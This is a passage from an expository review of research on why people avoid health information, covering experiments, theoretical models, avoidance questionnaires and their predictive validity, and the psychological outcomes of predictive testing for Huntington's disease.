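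Howell and Shepperd explain the avoidance by saying that people want to run their own lives and resent information that would dictate what they do. The experiments don't establish this, because a student could decline the information simply to avoid the discomfort of a cervical exam or the nuisance of lifelong pills. In pilot tests, people rated the harsher demands only 0.4 to 0.8 points more threatening to their autonomy on a seven-point scale, which seems a small difference to account for such large effects.

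The samples were also small, but a larger study found the same basic result. Hua registered her predictions in advance and used the same invented disease with 448 adults online. In the comparison group, 14.3% declined to see their risk, compared with 65.5% in the group that had to enter a date and time when they could speak to a doctor in order to see it.

This increase of 51 percentage points probably overstates how much people dread medical action. In the student experiments, the obligation would have applied only after a high-risk result, whereas Hua's participants had to enter a date as soon as they said yes. Some may have wanted the result but been put off by the form, or been unwilling to arrange anything medical through an online survey. Hua acknowledges that the requirement may have made the information seem harder to get as well as less welcome.

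### Threat and the means to cope

Howell, Shepperd and their colleagues also developed a broader model, in which people avoid information when the threat it poses exceeds their means of coping with it. "Threat" here means the discomfort a person expects to feel on learning something, not the danger of the disease. Hua and Howell later expanded threat to include anything bad about knowing, such as how other people might react, and expanded the means of coping to include money, time, knowledge, support from others and confidence in coping. The prospect of the same diagnosis might then deter someone who lives alone and can't afford treatment from finding out, but not someone with good insurance and a close family.

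If the model is right, strengthening people's resources should make them more willing to know, even if the news is no less alarming. Howell and Shepperd tested this in *Reducing Information Avoidance Through Affirmation* (2012). According to self-affirmation theory, people want to see themselves as good and capable, and a threat to one part of that picture hurts less when they have just thought about another part. The Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening* describes three studies with about 100 students each. Every student named a trait they valued, such as honesty or compassion. Half then wrote about a time they had shown that trait, and the other half wrote about a friend who had. All the students watched the TAA video, completed the calculator and decided whether to see their risk.

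In the first study, students who had written about themselves declined the result less often. Association for Psychological Science's *The Psychology of Health Screening* explains that in the second study, some students would be legally required to report to a hospital if they were at high risk, while others would only be advised to go. The requirement increased avoidance among students who had written about a friend but not among those who had written about themselves. In the third study, Howell and Shepperd told some students that pills could control the disease and others that nothing could. Students who had written about a friend avoided the result almost twice as often when the disease was untreatable, while those who had written about themselves seldom avoided it in either case.

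These results fit the model well. They also seem to support the idea that people avoid news about diseases they cannot control, but Hua did not find this effect. In her experiment, 9.6% of people declined the result when the disease had no treatment and 14.3% declined when it had one, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Her video mentioned that patients could manage their symptoms, which may have given people some sense of control. Even so, her groups were much larger, with about 150 people each, compared with about 25 students each in the 2012 study. It is still unclear whether treatability matters in experiments of this kind.

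*Coping self-efficacy influences health information avoidance* (2022) reports that confidence in one's ability to cope was associated with less avoidance, but general self-confidence was not. In a second study, people who thought about ways they had coped well were less likely to avoid learning their risk of a disease. Support from others may partly make up for low confidence in coping. Hua cites research by Chae and colleagues in which people who doubted their ability to cope avoided cancer information only if they also felt they had little support.

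### Whether self-affirmation works outside the laboratory

Haire, Lépine and colleagues (2023), in *Can Self-affirmation Encourage HIV-Prevention?*, studied whether self-affirmation would lead people to take an actual HIV test. They interviewed female sex workers in Senegal and analyzed the answers of 563. Interviewers had about half of the women talk about something that had made them proud, for nearly three minutes on average. Later in the interview, all the women could sign up for an HIV test the same day. About 36% of the self-affirmation group took the test, compared with 39% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. Self-affirmation also had no detectable effect on how likely the women thought they were to have HIV or on how many free condoms they took. Telling some of the women about effective HIV treatment did not help either.

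This was one of the largest experiments on self-affirmation and health, so it would probably have detected a large effect. But it is a weaker test of avoidance than its size suggests, because 83% of the women had taken an HIV test in the past year, and a woman who knows her recent result may see no need for another. Many also had good reason to worry about being seen at the clinic. Two-thirds feared discrimination because of their work, and a few minutes of feeling proud would not have reduced that danger.

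Much of the other research on self-affirmation measures what people do with information they have already received. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) pools 144 tests and finds that self-affirmation increases acceptance of health messages, intentions to change and behavior change. This suggests that self-affirmation reduces discounting, but it is not evidence that self-affirmation reduces avoidance.

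In *Effects of a self-affirmation intervention on responses to bowel cancer screening information*, Travis, Ashley and O'Connor (2024) gave 242 British adults aged 49 a leaflet about bowel cancer screening. Half had first affirmed themselves by writing about their good qualities or healthy habits. The four groups did not differ overall in anxiety, acceptance of the leaflet or intention to get screened. But the two affirmed groups combined were less anxious and more willing to be screened than the other two combined. One of the comparison groups had just written about hurting someone's feelings and being criticized, so part of the difference may come from making that group feel worse.

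### Other ways to reduce avoidance

Asking people to think about their decision can reduce avoidance. In *Reducing Health-Information Avoidance Through Contemplation* (2013), Howell and Shepperd found that people were more likely to learn their risk of type 2 diabetes if they had first completed a questionnaire about their motives. Listing and rating reasons for and against knowing also made people more likely to learn their risk of heart disease. So some avoidance may be a quick reaction that people drop when they examine it.

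Yang, King and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence that Mental Contrasting Reduces Health Information Avoidance*, compared a similar exercise with one they expected to work better. They asked 354 American adults online whether they wanted to know their risk of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Before deciding, one group listed three reasons to find out and three not to. The other group imagined their greatest fear about ignoring the risk and what they could lose by doing so. In the first group, 23.4% declined the result, compared with 12% in the second. After the researchers put back 80 people they had excluded for nonsensical answers, the rates were closer, at 22.7% and 14.8%.

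The second exercise did not ask people to consider what they might lose by finding out, so it may have worked by persuading them that it was better to know, rather than by making bad news easier to bear. It also did not lead them to ask for more information about melanoma or how to prevent it.

In an experiment with 776 adults who were behind on colorectal cancer screening, Hay, McQueen and colleagues (2025) used short videos meant to raise either people's confidence in what they could do or their sense of control over their health. The videos increased people's intention to get screened. As with Huntington's disease, people's intentions are a poor substitute for a count of how many get tested.

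These experiments are limited by their low stakes. Participants could accept or refuse a result with one click, the result was only a risk estimate, and nobody in the studies of TAA deficiency or melanoma received a real one. A few minutes of writing may change a decision like that, but no comparable experiment shows that it would get someone who has put off a Huntington's test for 15 years to go to a clinic.

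Persuading people to look may also not be enough. In four studies, William Meese (2022) examined whether avoidance and discounting both serve to protect a person's self-image. People who were generally inclined to avoid health information were also more likely to disparage the feedback they received. Meese concluded that people use one defense in place of the other. If so, some people whom an exercise persuades to see a result will then decide that the calculator was unreliable.

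### Anticipated regret

People who feel able to cope with bad news may still expect to regret hearing it. According to the model in *Cassandra's regret* (Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero, 2017), people choose not to know when they expect to regret knowing more than they would regret not knowing. The 25-year-old might compare how much she would regret knowing if she were healthy at 30 but unable to forget a positive result with how much she would regret not knowing if she fell ill at 45 with nothing saved.

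The model also applies to good news, because knowing in advance spoils a surprise. Unlike models based on threat, it explains why expectant parents would ask a doctor not to tell them the baby's sex.

Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero asked representative samples of more than 2,000 adults in Germany and Spain whether they would want to know about ten events, some bad and some pleasant. The bad events included the date and cause of their own or their partner's death, and whether their marriage would end in divorce. Between 85 and 90% did not want to know about the bad events, and 40 to 70% did not want to know about the pleasant ones. Only 1% wanted to know about all ten. The results were similar in the two countries.

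People who preferred not to know were also more averse to risk and more likely to have life or legal insurance. The two psychologists had predicted this, reasoning that insurance protects people from regretting that they were unprepared. But people also buy life insurance because they have children or a mortgage, so this is only indirect evidence about regret. *Predictors of Information Avoidance* provides more direct evidence, because its participants stated how much regret they expected. Compared with seekers, avoiders expected less regret from avoiding the information and more from seeking it. Still, people may report such feelings partly to justify a choice they have already made.

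According to the same paper's abstract, avoiders expected greater benefits and fewer drawbacks from the information than seekers did, and felt more in control and better able to cope. Sweeny and colleagues would predict the opposite. The result also fits badly with the findings on regret, since a person who expects to gain from information has little reason to regret seeking it. The two groups may be reversed in the abstract on these points.

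The surveys in Germany and Spain asked hypothetical questions. Nobody can learn the date of their death, so respondents had never had to think seriously about whether they wanted to, and they gave up nothing by declining. Most also had no particular use for the answer. The figure of 85 to 90% is therefore a poor guide to how many people would refuse a medical test. Hypothetical questions about testing for Huntington's disease underestimated how many people would refuse it.

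The model also predicts that people become less willing to know as the event comes closer. In the surveys, older adults were indeed less likely than younger ones to want to know when and how they or their partner would die. But participants in PHAROS took the Huntington's test more often as signs of the disease appeared. The two findings are not directly comparable, because a symptom also raises a person's odds of having the disease, whereas death is certain for everyone.

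### Action, feeling and understanding

Tali Sharot and Cass Sunstein (2020), in *How people decide what they want to know*, try to cover curiosity and avoidance with one model. They argue that people judge information by whether it would help them act, how it would make them feel, and whether it would help them understand something they care about. Each of these values can be positive, negative or zero, and people differ in how much weight they give to each:

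Value of knowing = (w₁ × action) + (w₂ × feeling) + (w₃ × understanding)

A person seeks the information if the total is positive and avoids it if the total is negative. Suppose a woman rates a Huntington's test at +2 for action, −3 for feeling and +1 for understanding. If she weighs all three equally, the total is 0 and she is indifferent. If she gives feeling double weight, the total is −3 and she refuses the test. If she gives action double weight, the total is +2 and she takes the test. Two people who give the test the same ratings could therefore make different choices because they weigh those ratings differently.

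The feeling term plays much the same role as anticipatory utility in the economic models. The main addition is understanding, which can explain why someone would want a result that is both upsetting and useless. For example, a woman may want to know her risk because she has wondered about it since childhood.

Kelly and Sharot (2021), in *Individual differences in information-seeking*, tested the model in five studies with more than 500 participants. They asked participants how much they wanted to know various facts about their health, about money and about how others saw them. Participants also rated how useful each fact would be, how it would make them feel, and how often they thought about the subject. All three ratings helped predict what people wanted to know. People differed in which rating mattered most, and these differences were fairly stable over time and related to mental health.

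The research shows that people can have a consistent style of deciding what to learn. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the same participants both rated the information and said whether they wanted it, and someone who has decided against learning a fact may then rate it as useless. How often a person thinks about a subject is also only a rough measure of how much a fact would help her understand it. The model's three weights can vary from person to person, so it can fit almost any single choice, and it is more useful for predicting someone's next decision from her earlier ones.

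### What predicts avoidance across studies

Each of these models implies that some people will avoid information more than others. Offer and colleagues tested 19 possible predictors of medical avoidance in a meta-analysis and found that 16 had a statistically significant correlation with it. The table shows the predictors most relevant to the models. A positive number means that people who score higher on a predictor tend to avoid more.

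| Predictor | Average correlation | 95% confidence interval | Range in single studies | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived stigma | 0.36 | 0.23 to 0.49 | 0.22 to 0.45 | 3 |
| Self-efficacy | −0.28 | −0.36 to −0.21 | −0.47 to −0.10 | 12 |
| Information overload | 0.26 | 0.19 to 0.32 | 0.11 to 0.48 | 12 |
| Trust in the medical system | −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.14 | −0.73 to 0.01 | 13 |
| Fatalism | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.26 | 0.03 to 0.32 | 12 |
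| Anxiety | 0.14 | 0.04 to 0.23 | −0.25 to 0.67 | 19 |
| Perceived threat | 0.00 | −0.07 to 0.07 | −0.42 to 0.28 | 19 |

None of these correlations is large. Stigma accounts for about 13% of the differences between people, overload for about 7% and anxiety for about 2%, based on squaring each correlation.

The evidence for the model of threat and resources is strongest for resources. People avoid medical information less when they feel capable of managing their health (self-efficacy) and more when they think their health is out of their hands (fatalism). People with a job, health insurance or a higher income also avoid it slightly less. In *Agency beliefs are associated with lower health information avoidance*, Orom, Schofield and colleagues (2021) also found, in two representative American samples, that people who felt they had little influence over their health were more likely to avoid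 information about diabetes and colorectal cancer.

Stigma has the highest average correlation, but that average comes from only three studies with 1,782 participants. The finding fits the idea that people fear a result would damage their standing with others. The finding for trust fits Sharot and Sunstein's model, because a result that a patient doesn't believe can't help her make decisions. The correlation for trust was −0.20 in North America and −0.73 in Africa, but the African figure equals the most extreme single result, so it presumably comes from one study.

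Information overload is harder to fit into the four models. A patient who ignores her tenth leaflet may be tired rather than afraid, and none of the models deals much with tiredness. Offer and colleagues point out that overload and stigma depend on people's surroundings as well as their character, so a clinic might reduce avoidance by sending fewer leaflets.

In a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, Konstantin Offer suggested that restoring trust in medicine could lead more people to engage with medical information. This is plausible, but the correlation does not establish it. Bad experiences with doctors could make people both distrustful and reluctant to be tested, and people who avoid doctors have fewer chances to learn to trust them. Anticipated regret is not among the 19 predictors, so the meta-analysis provides no evidence for or against Gigerenzer and Garcia-Retamero's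 model.

### Why perceived threat predicts nothing on average

The average association of zero between perceived threat and avoidance is the most surprising result, since most explanations of avoidance begin with threat. The estimate is fairly precise, as it comes from 19 studies with 32,510 participants, and a separate Bayesian analysis favored a zero average over a nonzero one by about 16 to 1. This counts against the simple claim that people avoid information more when they feel more threatened. A doctor would learn little about which patients will avoid a test by asking how threatened they feel.

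Although the average correlation is zero, threat apparently goes with more avoidance in some groups and less in others. About 97% of the variation between the studies reflects real differences rather than chance, and the width of the confidence interval implies that the true correlation ranges from roughly −0.3 in some settings to 0.3 in others.

Fear of cancer can lead a woman either to book a scan or to throw the invitation away, so worry could plausibly reduce or increase avoidance. In the surveys by Orom and colleagues, people who worried about a disease or had a family history of it avoided information less, while their estimate of their own risk made no difference. In the meta-analysis, however, anxiety went with slightly more avoidance.

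The model of threat and resources could explain a finding of no overall relationship between threat and avoidance, because threat may have opposite effects on people who cope well and people who cope badly. As an invented example, suppose that 30% of each group avoid a result when the threat is low. When the threat is high, avoidance rises to 50% among people who cope badly, but falls to 10% among people who cope well because the result seems more worth having. If the two groups are equally large, 30% of people avoid the result at either level of threat, and a researcher who ignores coping will find no relationship. The meta-analysis does not show whether real people divide in this way.

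"Threat" can refer to the disease or to the news. Someone may be terrified of Alzheimer's disease but not mind learning that her own risk is average. When Hua measured the two separately, the discomfort people expected from a result correlated with not wanting it at 0.27, while their perceived risk of the disease correlated at only 0.09, which could be due to chance. If many of the 19 studies measured how likely or serious people thought a disease was, those studies did not test the threat that Howell and Shepperd had in mind.

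Cause and effect may also run in the other direction. A man who never reads about diabetes and skips his blood tests can go on thinking his risk is low, as the optimal expectations model would predict. His avoidance makes him feel less threatened, which could mask any tendency of threat to increase avoidance. Surveys taken at a single time cannot separate the two effects.

Experiments can test whether threat changes the information people choose, because researchers decide who feels threatened. In the experiment behind *When freedom of choice leads to bias*, researchers measured participants' ambition, then told them that a certain level of it raised the risk of heart disease. The participants then chose what to read from a page of invented search results. Threat made them favor articles suggesting that there was no risk. This is selective exposure, the choice of agreeable material over disagreeable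 material, and it is a milder response than refusing to learn anything.

The zero correlation is therefore compatible with the threat model only if the model's supporters specify in advance who should respond to threat by avoiding information and who by seeking it. Otherwise a positive, a negative and a zero correlation would all count in its favor. A fair test would measure people's expected discomfort and their coping resources before offering them a real result, then check whether discomfort deters mainly those with few resources. Hua came close by measuring both and relating them to people's choices. Discomfort and other drawbacks of knowing were clearly associated with avoidance, but the result for resources is hard to interpret because she writes that a lack of resources increases people's reluctance, while the coefficient she reports is slightly negative.

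## Scales that measure the tendency to avoid information

Offering real test results to hundreds of people is slow and expensive, so many studies of avoidance instead use an avoidance scale, a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person tends to avoid a kind of information. On one of the two main scales, people say directly whether they want to know about a topic, while on the other they read descriptions of situations and say what they would want to know in each.

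### The Information Avoidance Scale

Howell and Shepperd, who ran the experiments on "TAA deficiency", published the Information Avoidance Scale in 2016. It has eight statements, each with a blank that researchers can fill with any topic. People rate how far they agree with each statement, usually from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Four statements express reluctance to know, and the other four express a wish to know. Researchers subtract each answer in the second group from 8 and then average all eight scores, so a higher average means more avoidance.

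The table paraphrases the statements and scores an invented woman on her risk of diabetes.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Her answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| I would prefer not to know it | 5 | 5 |
| I would steer clear of finding it out | 3 | 3 |
| I want to know it even if it upsets me | 4 | 8 − 4 = 4 |
| Not knowing it can be a comfort | 6 | 6 |
| I want to know it | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| I can imagine cases where I would rather not know it | 7 | 7 |
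| Knowing it matters | 6 | 8 − 6 = 2 |
| I want to know it right away | 3 | 8 − 3 = 5 |

Her points add up to 35, an average of 4.4, slightly above the midpoint of 4. She gives her highest rating to the statement that she can imagine cases where she would rather not know, and plenty of people who get tested could agree with that. Howell and Shepperd also made a short version from the second and third statements, on which she scores 3.5. A researcher who called everyone above the midpoint an avoider would count her as one on the full scale but not on the short one.

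The blank makes the scale easy to adapt. *The impact of magnetic resonance imaging anxiety on treatment adherence* fills it with the results of an MRI scan. Some researchers have also added statements. Siebenhaar, Köther and Alpers (2020), in *COVID-19 Information Avoidance Scale*, included one about limiting how much information about the virus one receives. *Health Information Avoidance and eHealth Literacy in Patients With Multiple Sclerosis* adds one about not wanting to encounter information that contradicts one's beliefs. Such additions change what the score means. Someone who checks the pandemic news once a day is limiting information without refusing it, and a dislike of contradiction is closer to selective exposure.

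People usually answer the eight statements consistently. Researchers measure this consistency with Cronbach's alpha, which is normally between 0 and 1, with higher values meaning more consistent answers. In *Identifying the psychological effects of nocebo education*, a version about the side effects of medicines had an alpha of 0.93, which implies an average correlation of about 0.62 between any two statements. Alpha was lower, at 0.71, for six statements about health in *Dyadic concordance and associations of beliefs with intentions to learn carrier results*, a study of genetic testing.

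A scale can easily get a high alpha by asking nearly the same question several times. Hua used several of the statements to ask people about their risk of a disease, and answers to the first two correlated at 0.90. Alpha also does not measure whether a person would get a similar score a month later.

Hua thinks the statements measure how much a person does not want information, rather than whether the person avoids it. A woman may not want to hear about a lump and still go to the doctor for her children's sake. Hua compared the statements with a questionnaire about habits, such as not reading about a disease or not discussing it with a doctor. The two correlated at only about 0.25, so people who would rather not know something often do little to avoid learning it.

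### The Information Preferences Scale

Ho, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2020) expected people to be reluctant to describe themselves in the abstract as people who avoid information. For *Measuring Information Preferences*, they therefore wrote scenarios in which someone could learn something useful but possibly unpleasant. In one, people imagine that they gave a toast at a wedding and can find out what the guests really thought of it. In another, they say whether they want to know how much their retirement savings would be worth if they had chosen a different fund.

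The scale has 13 questions: three about health, three about money, five about how others see the respondent, and two about information in general. Most are answered on a scale from 1 (definitely don't want to know) to 4 (definitely want to know). The score is the average of the answers, so a low score means more avoidance, the reverse of Howell and Shepperd's scale. Ho and colleagues tested the questions in three studies with 2,338 American online workers in total. The table shows how many respondents definitely or probably did not want to know the answer to each health question.

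| What the person could learn | Study 1 (380 people) | Study 2 (499 people) | Study 3 (1,459 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long they can expect to live | 44% | 37% | 21% |
| Whether they have a high risk of Alzheimer's disease | 21% | 20% | 20% |
| How much lasting damage stress has done to their body | 26% | 23% | 38% |

The Alzheimer's figure hardly changes between studies. In that scenario, people have already given a DNA sample to learn about their ancestors, and the extra result is free. This meets the economists' condition that the information should cost nothing, although the scenario is hypothetical. The other two figures change abruptly in the third study, in opposite directions. Ho and colleagues may have swapped them by mistake, since 38% for life expectancy and 21% for stress would fit the earlier results.

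The scale does not measure delay, which is also a form of deliberate avoidance. Ho and colleagues tried questions about delay in a pilot study, such as one about setting aside an envelope with a bill to open later. They dropped these questions because the answers were only weakly related to the rest of the scale. A person who intends to take a Huntington's test in five years could therefore score as someone who wants to know.

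Ho and colleagues used factor analysis to look for groups of questions that people answer in similar ways. The health questions formed one group, the money questions another, and the questions about other people's opinions a third. A model with these three groups and a general tendency to avoid information fitted the answers well. Alpha was between 0.77 and 0.86 for the whole scale but as low as 0.49 for the three money questions, so a score based on money alone is not very dependable.

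Participants in the second study answered the questions twice, four weeks apart. Their two scores correlated at 0.64 overall and 0.67 for health. This suggests a fairly lasting tendency, though a person's score could still change considerably.

### Single questions in national surveys

National surveys have little room for scales with eight statements or 13 scenarios. The US National Cancer Institute's Health Information National Trends Survey (HINTS) has asked people whether they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer. Hua cites an analysis in which nearly 40% of Americans said they would rather not know. *Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* reports that 39% of 2,974 healthy adults would rather not know their chance of developing cancer, and that the figures in another study were 30% for information about diabetes and 34% for information about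 colorectal cancer.

A single question is quick to ask, but its wording strongly affects the result. Some people tend to agree with whatever an interviewer suggests, and the HINTS statement counts all of them as avoiders. Howell and Shepperd's scale reduces this problem because half of its statements are worded so that agreement indicates less avoidance. Estimates for the same disease can also differ. Orom, Stanar and colleagues, in *Reasons people avoid colorectal cancer information*, estimated that about one in five people tend to avoid information about colorectal cancer, well below 34%.

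Far fewer people refuse when they can see a result at once. Hua had 1,651 adults complete an online calculator for one of six diseases and then offered them their risk compared with others of their age and sex. About 11% declined, including 9.5% for lung cancer and 8.8% for melanoma. These volunteers had just completed the calculator, and "yes" was already selected, so they probably declined less often than the general population would. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat the 39% as the share of Americans who would refuse a cancer test.

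*Developing a framework for understanding health information behavior change* cites research in which 21% of college women and 24% of women aged 35 and over chose not to learn their breast cancer risk. Refusal rates evidently depend on the offer as well as on the person.

### Measuring what people do

Researchers have also tried to measure avoidance without relying on what people say they want. Allard, Orom and colleagues (2022) presented one such measure in a poster, *Validation of a behavioral measure of health information avoidance*, at the Society of Behavioral Medicine's annual meeting. No full paper appears to have followed, so the measure so far lacks the published evidence that supports the two questionnaires.

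*Physical health mindsets and information avoidance* measured behavior as well as intention. To measure intention, it asked people how interested they were in learning their risk of prediabetes. It then asked whether they wanted to calculate their risk that day, and asked those who said yes to report their score. The last step can presumably identify people who agree to find out their risk but do not do so.

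Hua describes another approach, in which people rate phrases such as "learning my risk for diabetes" as soon as they flash on a screen. The time pressure gives them less chance to give the answer they think they should. This matters because, in Hua's second study, people who tended to present themselves in a good light also reported slightly more interest in their results (a correlation of −0.16 with not wanting them). However, a quick reaction may not predict well a decision that people take years to make, such as whether to be tested for Huntington's disease.

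### Whether scores predict real choices

An avoidance score is of little use unless it predicts whether people accept real information. Ho and colleagues tested this by offering 1,459 participants links to websites on six subjects. The health website estimated the visitor's risk of burnout. Others compared men's and women's pay, projected retirement income, described the local effects of climate change, or estimated personality from a photograph. The political links concerned either false claims by President Trump or donors to Democratic presidential candidates. Each person received two offers, two weeks apart, and answered the questionnaires on one of those occasions.

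For each extra point on the Information Preferences Scale, the odds of accepting an offer rose by a factor of 1.83 (95% confidence interval 1.48 to 2.28). The result was almost the same when people had answered the questionnaire two weeks before the offer, so a wish to be consistent with their answers cannot easily explain it.

Howell and Shepperd's scale did not predict the same choices. The odds changed by a factor of 0.95 per point, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.12. When Ho and colleagues put both scales and a third questionnaire into one model, they described Howell and Shepperd's scale as unrelated to people's choices, but their own figures contradict this. The scale's factor was 1.3, with an interval from 1.07 to 1.6, so people with higher avoidance scores accepted more often when their other scores were equal. This is most likely a statistical side effect of including two overlapping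 scales.

In Hua's study, by contrast, Howell and Shepperd's statements strongly predicted refusal. She used two of them to ask about the specific result on offer, and each extra point on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of refusal by 5.56. At that rate, if one person had a 5% chance of refusing, someone who scored one point higher would have a chance of about 23%.

The two studies differ in ways that favor Hua's result. Ho and colleagues filled the blank with broad topics, such as "my health", and then offered something specific, whereas Hua's questions matched her offer exactly. Her participants also answered just after choosing, and people who have just declined a result will naturally agree that they would rather not know it. Hua's finding therefore shows that the statements accurately describe a decision already made, but the study by Ho and colleagues is the better test of whether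 a scale can predict one.

Their test has a weakness too, because it probably measures indifference as well as avoidance. In the first round, 74% of those offered the burnout website declined, compared with 50% in the second. A fixed tendency to avoid bad news can't explain that change. Many of those who declined were probably online workers who just wanted to finish the survey.

Scores are also related to health behavior. Orom, Ramer and colleagues (2024), in *Colorectal cancer information avoidance is associated with screening adherence*, found that people who avoided information about the disease were less likely to be up to date with screening. This fits the idea that avoidance keeps people from being screened, but people who seldom see a doctor may also have fewer chances to be screened or to be told why it matters.

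### Whether the scales measure something else

A scale could predict refusals while measuring something other than avoidance. Someone with little curiosity may leave a result uncollected without dreading it, like many of the Malawians who collected their results once they were offered a voucher. Someone who distrusts the clinic may refuse because she thinks the result is worthless. A useful avoidance scale should therefore measure something distinct from anxiety, curiosity and trust.

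The scores overlap only slightly with anxiety. In Hua's second study, which used two statements adapted from Howell and Shepperd's scale, emotionally stable people were somewhat less likely to say they did not want their result (a correlation of −0.23). On the Information Preferences Scale, people higher in neuroticism, the tendency to experience unpleasant emotions easily, wanted to know slightly less (a correlation of −0.17). In *Dealing With the COVID-19 Infodemic*, people who found news about the virus distressing avoided it more, but among people who were equally distressed and similar in other respects, those with more general anxiety avoided it less.

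Curiosity correlated at 0.22 with scores on the Information Preferences Scale. Measurement error in questionnaires lowers correlations, but correcting for it with the reported alphas (0.80 and 0.90) raises this one only to about 0.26. Distrust is also distinct from avoidance. In the COVID-19 study, trust in information sources explained about 5% of the variation in avoidance beyond what distress explained.

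These results show that avoidance scores measure something beyond anxiety, curiosity or trust. That something may not be dread, because neither scale includes a question about why people don't want to know. In one of the money scenarios, for example, 17 to 21% of people did not want to know how much their theater tickets cost. They may have wanted to avoid spoiling a pleasant evening, or they may not have cared about the price.

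### Predicting one person's choice

A scale that works for groups may be almost useless for an individual. Averaged over both rounds, 61% of participants in the third study by Ho and colleagues declined the information they were offered. Each extra point on the scale raised the chance of accepting by 12 percentage points. Scores had a standard deviation (a measure of their typical spread) of about 0.6 points, so a person one standard deviation above the average was about 7 points more likely to accept than the average person:

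- Someone who wants information more than about five in six people do: 61 − 7 = 54% chance of declining.
- Someone who wants it less than about five in six people do: 61 + 7 = 68% chance of declining.

The best guess is that both people will decline, so their scores do not change the prediction. These figures imply a correlation of roughly 0.15 between score and choice, which means that scores account for about 2% of the differences in what people choose. The scale predicted choices better for the burnout website, where the same calculation gives 48% and 76%, but its predictions would still be wrong for many individuals.

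A person's score can also change within weeks. Suppose a woman scores 2.1 in the second study, where the average was 2.66 and the standard deviation 0.56. With a retest correlation of 0.64, her expected score four weeks later is 2.66 − 0.64 × 0.56 = 2.3. The likely range is about 1.5 to 3.1, assuming that scores have the same average and spread the second time. She could then score as a strong avoider or as someone keener to know than most. A clinic should therefore not use one questionnaire to decide which patients not to approach with information.

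### One general tendency or several

People who avoid one kind of information tend to avoid others, but not reliably. In the second study by Ho and colleagues, the underlying tendency to avoid health information correlated at 0.54 with the tendency to avoid other people's opinions, and at 0.39 with the tendency to avoid information about money. These correlations correspond to shared variance of about 29% and 15%, so someone who refuses to look at their pension may still be willing to hear their cholesterol level.

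Real choices show a similar pattern. Each extra point on the three health questions went with a chance of visiting the burnout website that was 11 percentage points higher. The difference was 8 percentage points for climate change and 6 for the Democrats' donors. For pay, retirement income, personality and Trump's claims, it was between −2 and 2, too small to distinguish from zero. The full 13-question scale predicted choices outside health better, with differences of 22 percentage points for pay and 13 for climate change. A general tendency seems to exist, but the three health questions measure it poorly.

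Avoidance varies somewhat even between diseases. Hua's participants were less willing to learn their risk of stroke than their risk of osteoporosis. However, the averages were close (2.11 and 1.79 on a five-point scale), and refusal rates did not differ significantly.

A health scale is therefore a weak basis for predicting who will avoid a financial statement or which judges will disengage from an AI system's argument. Even a questionnaire on the right subject may not predict avoidance. Ho and colleagues also gave participants an existing measure of receptiveness to opposing views, which seems well suited to political information, but it did not predict whether liberals or conservatives accepted the political links.

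Ho and colleagues wrote five new questions about work, including whether people would want to know if automation threatened their job in the next ten years. About 14% would not want to know this, while 41% would not want to know how much of their working day they wasted. The new questions predicted who would look at the pay comparison, but no better than the questions about money did, even though those had not predicted who would look at the retirement calculator.

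## Whether declining to know is a mistake

An avoidance scale can identify people who would rather not know something, but it can't show whether they would be better off knowing. If the 25-year-old whose father has Huntington's disease asked her friends about the test, some might say that she is hiding from a fact she needs, and others that the decision is hers alone. Both could be right, because declining the test could be a mistake and still be her decision to make.

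### The case for finding out

The argument that she is making a mistake has three premises:

1. Knowing her result would help her make better decisions.
2. She declines it because she expects it to distress her, and people overestimate how much such news will distress them.
3. She should do whatever leaves her better off overall.

If all three are true, she should take the test.

How much a result helps with decisions varies from person to person. *Living with Risk, Aging with Uncertainty*, a review of research on Huntington's families, mentions decisions about medical care and children, as well as easier access to support. But a result helps with a decision only if it changes what the person does. *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* (Doheny, Dimond and colleagues, 2026) describes Sandra, a patient who had already traveled around the world, retrained for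 a job she preferred and moved to a place she liked, partly because she might have the gene. Another patient, Richard, hoped that a bad result would push him to live life to the full. When his counselor pointed out that he could do that either way, Richard agreed but said he lacked the motivation, and he also predicted that he might turn up at work drunk after a bad result.

"Better off" has to include how a person feels before any symptoms appear, as it does in the economic models in which avoidance can be the best choice. The argument therefore depends heavily on how much distress a result causes.

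### How people feel after learning their result

In *The Tiresias complex*, Wexler (1992) insisted on special training and precautions before any clinic offered predictive testing for Huntington's disease. Many doctors feared that bad news would lead to breakdowns and suicides.

The early results on testing were reassuring. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing program for a year, with counseling before and after the test. The 58 people whose risk had gone down were less distressed at every follow-up than before the test. The 37 whose risk had gone up showed no significant change at any single follow-up, but their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. Well-being fell among the 40 people whose risk stayed the same, and after a year they were more depressed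 than either of the other groups.

Everyone in the program had come forward about testing, so the results may not show that people who never wanted to know would be better off with bad news than with none. Laboratories still relied on linkage analysis, which sometimes gave no clear answer, so some of the 40 may have wanted a result and failed to get one. Their low mood might then have been disappointment.

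A group of 37 is also too small to reveal rare, severe harms. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* (Almqvist et al., 1999) used questionnaires sent to testing centers around the world and covered 4,527 people who had taken the test. Afterwards, 5 killed themselves, 21 attempted suicide and 18 entered a psychiatric hospital, a total of 44 people (0.97%).

All five people who died already had signs of the disease, which is itself linked to suicide. In *Risk of mortality from suicide in patients with Huntington's disease is increased*, Alothman, Marshall and colleagues (2022) estimate that the odds of dying by suicide are about nine times as high for patients in England as for people without the disease. Among people without symptoms, though, the test result does seem to matter. Thirteen of them had a crisis within a year of the test, and 11 of the 13 had received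 bad news, although fewer than half of people at 50% risk usually receive it. People who were unemployed or had a recent history of psychiatric problems were also at higher risk. The survey had no comparison group of untested people, and centers could report only the crises they had heard about.

Distress can also return after most studies have ended. In the Dutch testing program, carriers felt more hopeless a week after their result, then improved over the next year and a half. But seven to ten years after the test, as they neared the age when symptoms usually begin, they felt more hopeless than they had before it. The carriers who never came back for follow-up had been more distressed before the test than those who did, so the averages probably understate how distressed carriers were.

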